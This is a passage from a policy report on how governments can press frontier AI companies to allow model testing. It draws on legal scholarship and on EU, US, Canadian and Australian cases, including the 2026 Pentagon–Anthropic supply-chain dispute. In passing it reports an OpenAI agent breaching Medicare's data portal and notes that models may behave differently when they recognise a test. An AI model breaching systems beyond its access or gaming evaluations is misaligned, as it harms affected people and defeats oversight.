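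A new statute works poorly as the top level of such a pyramid. It can take years to pass, and it applies to the companies that cooperated as well as the one that refused. The government also can't easily withdraw it as a reward for better behaviour. When a company refuses a request, an AISI official can only ask again or appeal to ministers. A backstop power, a legal power held in reserve in case voluntary cooperation fails, would add a level above these. The legislature would already have acted, so a company could no longer hope for the bill to fail, and the delay would be much shorter. Companies would still lobby, but mostly before the power existed.

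Without such a power, the company has to guess whether legislators will carry out their threat. Passing a law uses up time and political favours, so legislators may drop the matter after a refusal, and a company that expects this will ignore the threat. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses ten American case studies and game theory to work out when a threat is credible. It identifies three sources of credibility. Legislators may have committed themselves in advance, so that backing down would embarrass them. They may have a reputation for carrying out their threats. Or they may be angry enough to go ahead even when they would be better off giving up.

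Preparatory steps towards a law also make the threat more credible. In *Ruling by bullying*, a study of how officials put pressure on internet companies, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) reasons that hearings, white papers and formal requests for information have more effect than words alone because they show more commitment. Companies have more reason to raise their estimate of p when a minister has published a draft bill and reserved parliamentary time for it than when a minister has only said in a speech that a law is "under consideration", which involves almost no commitment.

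### The dispute over government by threat

When a threat works, no law is passed, which worries many legal scholars. Legislators debate a bill in public and vote on it, and courts can review the result. An official who gets the same concession in a private meeting avoids all of this. Halfteck lists several ways threats bypass the American system: a few legislators can change a company's behaviour without a majority, the president has nothing to veto, the states may lose some of their powers, and judges have no statute to strike down or interpret. He accepts that threats can be efficient in the short run but concludes that they have no good use, because their long-run harm to democracy, stability and investment outweighs the benefit.

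In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends the use of threats in new and fast-changing industries. He writes about regulatory agencies, which may threaten new rules or enforcement, but much of his argument also applies to legislators. In his view, an agency that can't use threats has to make a binding rule or leave the industry alone. An early rule may rest on poor information, last for decades and face years of litigation. If the agency does nothing, companies will set the industry's practices without any public say. A threat is quick, and officials can usually withdraw it if it proves mistaken. Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

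One example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. Powell told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The commission had made no such rule. The next year it opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month the company settled for $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or that the commission had authority over the matter.

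Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, thinks the same case counts against Wu. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a commission order enforcing similar principles against Comcast, because the commission lacked jurisdiction. The threat to Madison River had therefore achieved something the commission probably could not have ordered. Brito also denies that agencies must choose between making a rule and doing nothing, since they can hold inquiries and workshops until they know enough to decide. He argues that officials who understand a new industry too poorly to write a good rule are just as likely to make a bad threat. Wu had already argued that companies can ignore a threat, but Brito points out that a threat they could safely ignore would have no purpose.

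Brito's example is the maker of Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. Children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission objected to the age label, the company changed it, added warnings and worked with the agency on a recall. The company went out of business anyway, which Brito blames on the agency's threats. This is only one case, and the danger to children was real, but it illustrates why companies doubt that concessions will protect them.

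Frontier AI fits Wu's description of a fast-changing industry. His argument is strongest for details that soon go out of date, such as which hacking tests a model should take. It is weaker for whether a government may inspect a model at all, because a right of inspection would stay useful as the technology changed. Brito would instead have the agency investigate first, which assumes that it can get the facts. Britain would need a law or a successful threat before AISI could carry out such an investigation.

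Both sides could accept more openness about threats. Álvarez Ugarte regards informal pressure as a normal part of making rules, and notes that only US courts have treated it as a constitutional problem. But because companies rarely sue and outsiders can't judge conversations they don't know about, he proposes making routine communications between regulators and companies more transparent. The White House has done the opposite with its testing framework.

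Halfteck proposes replacing threats with laws that set the outcome legislators want, take effect after a delay, and expire under stated conditions. Companies would have time to act first, as they do under a threat, but the legislature would already have voted in public. This would meet many of the objections to secrecy, though it would not help a government that lacks the votes to pass such a law.

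### Conditions for success

The theory predicts that a company will give a government more than it first agreed to, and keep its word, when these conditions hold:

- **Cost:** The company expects the law to cost it more than the new demand and its existing concessions combined, after allowing for the chance that the law never passes and for the delay if it does.
- **Lobbying:** Stopping or weakening the bill would cost the company more than it would save.
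- **Credibility:** Legislators would still want the law after a refusal, and they have shown this by drafting a bill, holding hearings or carrying out earlier threats.
- **Protection for companies that comply:** The company believes that it can avoid the law by keeping its promise.
- **Checking:** Officials can find out whether the company has kept its promise, and they can revive the threat quickly if it hasn't.
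- **No free ride:** A company that refuses can't escape the law because its rivals agreed.
- **Smaller penalties:** Officials have something to use against a minor or partial refusal, for which nobody would believe a threat of new legislation.

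## What happened when other industries resisted voluntary rules?

European carmakers, phone manufacturers, American chemical companies and social media platforms have made voluntary commitments that delivered less than the public or a government wanted. The European Union (EU) replaced the commitments on cars and phone chargers with laws, and it had already passed a law on social media when Twitter abandoned its commitment. No law replaced the chemical industry's programme, which is still running.

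### Carmakers and the 140-gram promise

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008. New cars sold in the EU had averaged 186 g in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. EU governments wanted 120 g by 2010 at the latest, so the carmakers would have fallen short of that target even if they had kept their promises.

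The European Commission threatened to legislate if the agreement failed. Its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) stated that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control. It also set an interim target of 165 to 170 g for 2003. The Commission and ACEA agreed to monitor progress together, and from 2000 an EU scheme tracked the emissions of new cars using data from national governments.

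ACEA beat the interim target, reaching 162.5 g in 2003, but its average fell by only 2.8 g in the next three years, compared with 6.7 g in the three years before. Carmakers were improving their engines but also selling bigger and more powerful cars. In February 2007, with almost two years left, the Commission said that "the voluntary agreement did not succeed" and promised a law (the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007)).

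ACEA missed its target. Its 2008 average was 152.3 g according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010). The Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives 153.3 g because it leaves out a 0.7% correction for a change in the test procedure. In 2009 the Japanese makers reached 142.6 g and the Korean makers 141.8 g. The Commission considered these results very close to their target, although the recession had helped by changing what people bought.

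Carmakers still achieved roughly 70% of the reduction needed to get from 186 g to 140 g, but the agreement didn't cause all of it. Diesel cars, which emitted less CO2 per km, rose from 31% of new cars in 2000 to 51% in 2008, and some buyers would probably have switched to diesel without the agreement.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average limit of 130 g of CO2 per kilometre for new cars and a target of 95 g from 2020. It based each manufacturer's target on the weight of its cars. The 130 g standard applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. National governments had to record the emissions of every new car, and the Commission had to publish each manufacturer's results every year.

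A manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay a fine for every car it sold. Until 2018 the fine was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019 it was €95 for every gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 10 g would owe €710 million at the earlier rates and €950 million at the later ones. ACEA's members paid nothing for their shortfall in 2008 because the agreement was voluntary. At the earlier rates, the shortfall would have cost them about €10.7 billion on the 11.5 million cars they sold that year.

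The law was stricter than the promise, but it gave carmakers until 2015 to comply fully, seven years after ACEA should have reached 140 g. Manufacturers could also count each very low-emission car as up to 3.5 cars when calculating their average. The European Parliament said the gradual start allowed for the industry's long production cycles. That is reasonable, but the concessions also fit the prediction that an industry unable to stop a bill will try to weaken it.

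### Apple and the common phone charger

In 2009 phone companies used about 30 charging systems. The European Commission brokered a voluntary agreement in which the major manufacturers, including Apple, promised to support a common connector based on micro-USB. The number of systems fell to three, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), and most of the world adopted the same approach.

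Instead of adopting the common connector, Apple introduced its own Lightning connector in 2012. The agreement allowed this because companies could keep their own designs if they offered an adaptor, so Apple resisted the agreement's purpose without breaking its terms. It had a commercial reason to do so, since the Commission found that accessories for brands with their own connectors sold at above-average prices.

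The companies renewed the agreement twice before it expired in 2014. That year EU legislators gave the Commission a backstop power to ensure that devices worked with common chargers, but did not explicitly say it could impose a single connector. The Commission kept seeking a new voluntary agreement instead.

In March 2018 the industry offered a voluntary agreement on phone chargers. It covered only smartphones and wired charging, and it allowed cables with a USB-C plug at one end and a company's own connector at the other, so Apple could have kept Lightning. The European Commission rejected the offer as unsatisfactory, and several members of the European Parliament blamed the "vetoes of strong market players" for the weakness of voluntary approaches.

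Apple argued in 2019 that a single standard would "freeze innovation rather than encourage it", according to *Radio Equipment Directive (2022)*, an encyclopedia article. The objection had some merit, because Micro-USB, the standard chosen in 2009, was already giving way to USB-C, and a law passed in 2009 might have slowed that change. But the change also weakens Apple's case for Lightning, because the other manufacturers moved from one shared standard to a better one.

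The European Commission proposed a common charger law in September 2021, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in June 2022. The law applied to every manufacturer, but TIME's headline, *Apple Products Set to Use Common Charging Point*, mentioned only Apple. The EU signed Directive 2022/2380 in November 2022, requiring USB-C on phones from 28 December 2024 and on laptops from 28 April 2026.

The directive went well beyond the 2009 agreement. *A common charger for electronic devices* (Šajn, 2021) lists tablets, digital cameras, headphones, handheld games consoles and portable speakers among the devices in the original proposal. The final law also required a common charging protocol, which affects how fast a device charges, and gave buyers the option of a device without a charger. After using Lightning on new iPhones for 11 years, Apple switched to USB-C in September 2023, 15 months before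 the deadline.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply after accidents such as the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. To be members of the association, companies had to follow the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

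The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside inspections, and by 2000 it had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used the reports of toxic chemical releases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had required from factories since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, both before and after the programme began. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

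When King and Lenox totaled the releases of 246 chemicals, they weighted each one by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the smallest spill that companies had to report to the government, which was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size, in a given part of the industry and in a given year. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions:

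relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They combined these scores for each firm and compared how quickly members and non-members improved. They controlled for the firm's size, how much of its business was in chemicals, and how well known it was, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Some versions also controlled for fixed differences between firms.

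Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than others in their part of the industry. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. Lenox went further in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record gains respectability by joining, and it has less reason to improve if outsiders can't check what it does. But dirtier firms may differ from cleaner ones in ways the researchers could not measure, so it is hard to blame the programme for their slow progress.

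Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, addressed that problem with data from a longer period, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They found that membership increased plants' pollution relative to that of similar plants outside the programme. This is stronger evidence than the original study's that the programme failed to make members cleaner.

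The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, which found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. The two findings are compatible because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had more reason to follow the safety code than to cut pollution. Similarly, AI companies have more reason to publicise what their models can do than to let outsiders inspect them.

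The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, 16 years after the programme began. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that this had no statistically significant effect on how fast members' emissions fell compared with non-members'. Auditing a company's management system may therefore do little to change its emissions.

The programme continues under the association's new name. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. These figures compare members only with their own past emissions, so they can't show whether the programme caused the changes.

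### Twitter and the disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Their commitments included acting against fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent. The Commission found the signatories' early reports patchy and pressed for a stronger code, which Twitter and others signed in June 2022. The new version included commitments to give researchers better access to platforms' data.

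Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and the company left the code in May 2023 without penalty. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, responded on Twitter: "You can run but you can't hide."

Breton could say this because the EU had already adopted the Digital Services Act, a law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Its obligations applied to Twitter, by then renamed X, from late August 2023. X could still stay out of the voluntary code, but it could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by doing so. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the company in December 2023.

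In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the act, starting in July. Companies could still refuse to sign it. Those that signed could use it as evidence that they were meeting their legal duty to reduce risks, and their compliance became subject to independent audits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with a law.

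Linking the code to the law did not stop companies from reducing their commitments. In January 2025, for example, Google told the Commission that it would not add the fact-checking the code envisaged to its search results or YouTube videos. Companies have a reason to promise less if they expect their promises to carry more legal weight.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act. The decision rested on three grounds:

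- X misled users by selling its blue tick, which had previously marked accounts whose owners Twitter had verified.
- X's public database of advertisements lacked important information and was difficult to use.
- X obstructed researchers' access to public data, including by forbidding them to collect it automatically.

The Commission did not fine X for leaving the code or for allowing disinformation. It was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and manipulation. It is harder for officials to judge whether a company has done enough about disinformation than to read its terms of service and see that they forbid researchers from collecting data.

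Of the grounds for the decision against X, data access is the closest parallel to a dispute over model access. Researchers need a platform's data to find out what is happening on it, so a company that restricts access also makes its other failures harder to prove. After the decision, X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the problems with advertising and data access, and did not have to open its data at once.

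### How long escalation took

The three laws arrived years after the companies first made their promises, and two of them gave the companies still more time to comply.

| Case | First promise | Binding law | Law compared with the promise | Who measured the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1998 | Adopted 2009, fully in force 2015 | Stricter, but later | National governments and the Commission |
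| Chargers | 2009 | Signed 2022, in force for phones 2024 | More devices and no exception for Apple | Anyone who looked at the connector |
| Responsible Care | 1989 | None | Not applicable | Academics using compulsory pollution reports |
| Disinformation | 2018 | Adopted 2022, in force for Twitter 2023 | Wider duties with fines, but the code stayed voluntary | The Commission, with researchers' access in dispute |

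Most of the delay in the car and charger cases came before anyone proposed a law. The Commission waited more than eight years before announcing it would legislate on car emissions, and EU legislators adopted the regulation about two years later. On chargers, the Commission spent 12 years on voluntary agreements and studies, and legislators then took 14 months to adopt a law. The COVID-19 pandemic caused some of the delay over chargers, but the Commission had also spent years trying to revive an agreement that Apple had no reason to strengthen.

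A government could save time by setting an early deadline and preparing a bill before that date. But this can go wrong. ACEA met the interim target for cars, which removed the most obvious reason to act, and then made little progress for three years. A government would do better to check progress every year and respond when it slows.

The companies that resisted voluntary rules eventually faced stricter ones, but resisting may still have been in their interest. Apple sold Lightning accessories for more than a decade, and ACEA's members avoided any penalty for missing their target. In the bargaining model, a strict law in ten years may cost a company less than a modest concession today.

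The disinformation case moved faster once Twitter left, because the law was already in place. The fine still came two and a half years after Twitter's departure. A backstop power shortens the wait, but officials have to collect evidence and give the company a chance to respond.

### How AI differs

Eleven years passed between the carmakers' promise to cut CO2 emissions and the law that replaced it. Governments have been testing frontier AI models for only about three years, and companies have replaced their leading models several times in that period. A law that comes years late can still reduce the problem caused by car emissions. But if a company refuses to let officials test a dangerous model before release, a later law can't restore that chance.

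ACEA made one promise on behalf of all its members, so when their combined average was too high, no individual carmaker had clearly broken it. The 2009 law solved this by giving each manufacturer its own target. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and officials can already negotiate with each of them separately, which makes it easier to identify a company that refuses. But one refusal also matters more than Apple's did, because the company that stays out could be the one with the most dangerous model.

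The EU could impose its rules on Apple and X, though both are based abroad, because they wanted to keep their European customers. But a government testing AI models wants access before a company has any product to sell, and the model may exist only on computers in another country. The government can make testing a condition of entering its market, but the company may then delay its launch there. Britain is more exposed to such delays than the EU because its market is much smaller.

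A company's home government may also take its side. In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, the US State Department barred Breton, who had by then left the Commission, from entering the country. It accused him of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Officials in Britain or the EU who try to force an American AI company to open its models could face similar retaliation.

Carmakers and the European Commission agreed on a standard test that measured each car's emissions in grams of CO2 per kilometre. The test was imperfect, and the 2009 law required a review of whether it reflected emissions on the road. AI testers have no equivalent measure. They can count how many hacking tasks a model completes, but the result depends on the tasks, the time and tools they give it, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A company accused of releasing an unsafe model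 can therefore dispute the measurement more easily than a carmaker can.

Governments can avoid part of this problem by requiring access instead of a particular level of safety. Officials can easily check whether a company gave them a model 30 days before release, removed the safeguards and let them examine the weights. Responsible Care shows the danger of requiring only procedures, since companies could follow its codes without polluting less. But its members chose their own targets and assessed themselves, whereas a government tester would know at once if a company had not delivered its model.

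## What can a government do without passing a new law?

Governments can already press an AI company that refuses a request, and most of their options take weeks or months, while a new law takes years. From weakest to strongest, officials can ask privately, criticise the company in public, stop buying from it, enforce consumer and safety law against it, label it a security risk, or order it to supply what they want. They can also use export controls, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. The stronger measures can cost a company billions of dollars, but legislators designed few of them to give testers access to a model.

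### Requests, publicity and summonses

A government needs no legal basis to make a private request, and a company can legally refuse it. CAISI relies on companies wanting to look responsible and fearing regulation if they refuse. According to The Next Web, the Trump administration's preference for light regulation weakens that fear.

Publicity makes it harder for a company to refuse. A minister can criticise a company by name or summon its executives, although such a summons usually isn't legally binding. Legislatures have stronger powers over people within their jurisdiction. In 2018 a House of Commons committee made an American software developer who was visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, stayed abroad and declined the committee's invitations without penalty.

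Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February 2026, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025. Its staff had discussed telling the police but decided the account did not meet the company's threshold for doing so. Solomon wanted an explanation and stronger safety measures. After the meeting on 24 February, he said OpenAI had offered nothing substantial. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act quickly.

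Two days later OpenAI promised to refer more accounts to the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian officers, and get better at catching banned users who return. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new rules. Parliament had not voted on a new law, so publicity and a vague threat of legislation were enough. But Canada was asking for changes that were easy to make, at a time when refusing would have looked terrible. OpenAI also kept control of the criteria, and its promise gave Canadian officials no legal right to check how it applied them.

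Australia had less to bargain over. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November the government was still only planning tougher rules. Australian privacy law already requires organisations to give notice of serious breaches of data they hold, but it places no such duty on whoever broke in. Public anger might persuade OpenAI to report the next incident sooner, but Australia could require this only by creating a new legal duty.

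### Government contracts and consumer law

Procurement law gives agencies wide freedom to choose suppliers, so a government can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. It can also make testing a condition of purchase. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Anthropic's Claude before approving it for military use. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

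A government can use its purchasing power to influence a company only if the company wants the contract, and only over the models it wants to sell to the government. A developer with plenty of private customers can give up government sales. Officials may also want the product too much to carry out a threat to refuse to buy it.

Consumer law applies even to companies that sell nothing to the government. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include breaking a public promise that mattered to customers. If a company advertised that government testers had checked its model when they had not, the FTC might have a case. The FTC can also require a company to delete models, as it did in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company that had built facial recognition models with users' photos.

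The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC could use this power to demand a company's own test results. It would have a weaker case for demanding new hacking or weapons tests, because its job is to protect consumers and competition, and a company could argue that national security falls outside that job.

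Italy's data protection authority used privacy law in a similar way in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about a month later after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The order worked quickly because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, but the authority could demand only changes related to privacy.

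### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. While those limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

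That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put the same clause in every AI contract.

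Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

Officials replied that the law already limits the military, and that a supplier should not add a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the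 government in one of the two resulting cases. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no such control over Amodei. This is a good argument for buying from somebody else, but Hegseth went further. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

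Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally made the designation on 3 March under a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). On 4 March Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei new contract wording, writing that "we are very close here".

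Several agencies cut off access to Claude within days, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a summary of the court's recent work, notes that the Pentagon chose this route instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

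### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one suit there and challenged everything else before Judge Rita Lin in California.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation |
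| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Left the section 4713 designation in force but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao issued the April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, and thought the balance favoured the government, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

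Lin found that the Pentagon had very little evidence. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. The government stopped relying on this warning after Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin thought this risk applied to many other software suppliers.

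The government's remaining justification was its loss of trust in Anthropic, which it tied to the company's statements in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for speech, denied it a hearing before acting, and misused section 3252. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and the official required by the rules to assess the risk had not assessed it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

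The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference and read the 2018 act more broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The act covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, Anthropic's reasons for what it did were irrelevant.

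According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

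Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had joined the April order, dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the act at deceptive and subversive conduct. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* traces part of the disagreement to the statutes. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who might "subvert" a system, whereas the 2018 act uses the milder word "manipulate", so the courts could both be right about the laws they were reading. Their conclusions about free speech are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same officials' motives in the same week. Lin has the better evidence on that point, since Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" in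 the announcement. The majority's strongest fact is that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic had refused the clause, though the company had advocated AI safety for years.

Both final rulings remain in effect, so the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of military systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to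 pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to accept its clause. In September it said it had stopped using the company's products, although the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had been using Anthropic's Mythos model after the designation. The department did find another supplier in OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The punishment may also influence companies that have not yet refused anything. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

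### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its best-known power lets the government make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but individuals can also face up to a year in prison, which is a serious threat.

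Hegseth probably could not have used this power to rewrite Anthropic's terms. The rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were such terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The government would have replied that they were restrictions on use, which the exception was not meant to protect. No court has settled the question for AI. An order to retrain Claude to perform tasks it refused would have been even more doubtful, because the government would have been demanding a new product.

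The act also lets officials collect information, a power that fits a demand for testing much better. They can issue subpoenas, require reports, and inspect a company's records and premises when necessary to administer the act. President Joe Biden used this power in October 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their security measures for model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the companies never had to defend a refusal in court.

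A future president could try again and ask for source code or training records. The company would probably object that general safety research has too little to do with defence production. The government would have a stronger case for seeking records about a model's hacking ability than about its political bias. Officials would also have trouble making a company run a new test under a power that covers existing records. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, which gives opponents regular chances to narrow it.

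### What the courts allow

American officials may try to persuade a company, but the Constitution limits how they can threaten it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the conduct of Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator who had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the gun group. The association alleged that she had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials can criticise speech as harshly as they like, but they can't threaten to use government power to suppress it, even by pressuring a third party.

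To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A CAISI official who asks for an extra month of testing is using persuasion, but one who adds that the company may have trouble with its export licences is making a threat. That threat violates *Vullo* only if its purpose is to punish or suppress speech. A demand for hacking tests mostly concerns what a product can do, so it would be much easier to defend than a demand that a model stop criticising the president.

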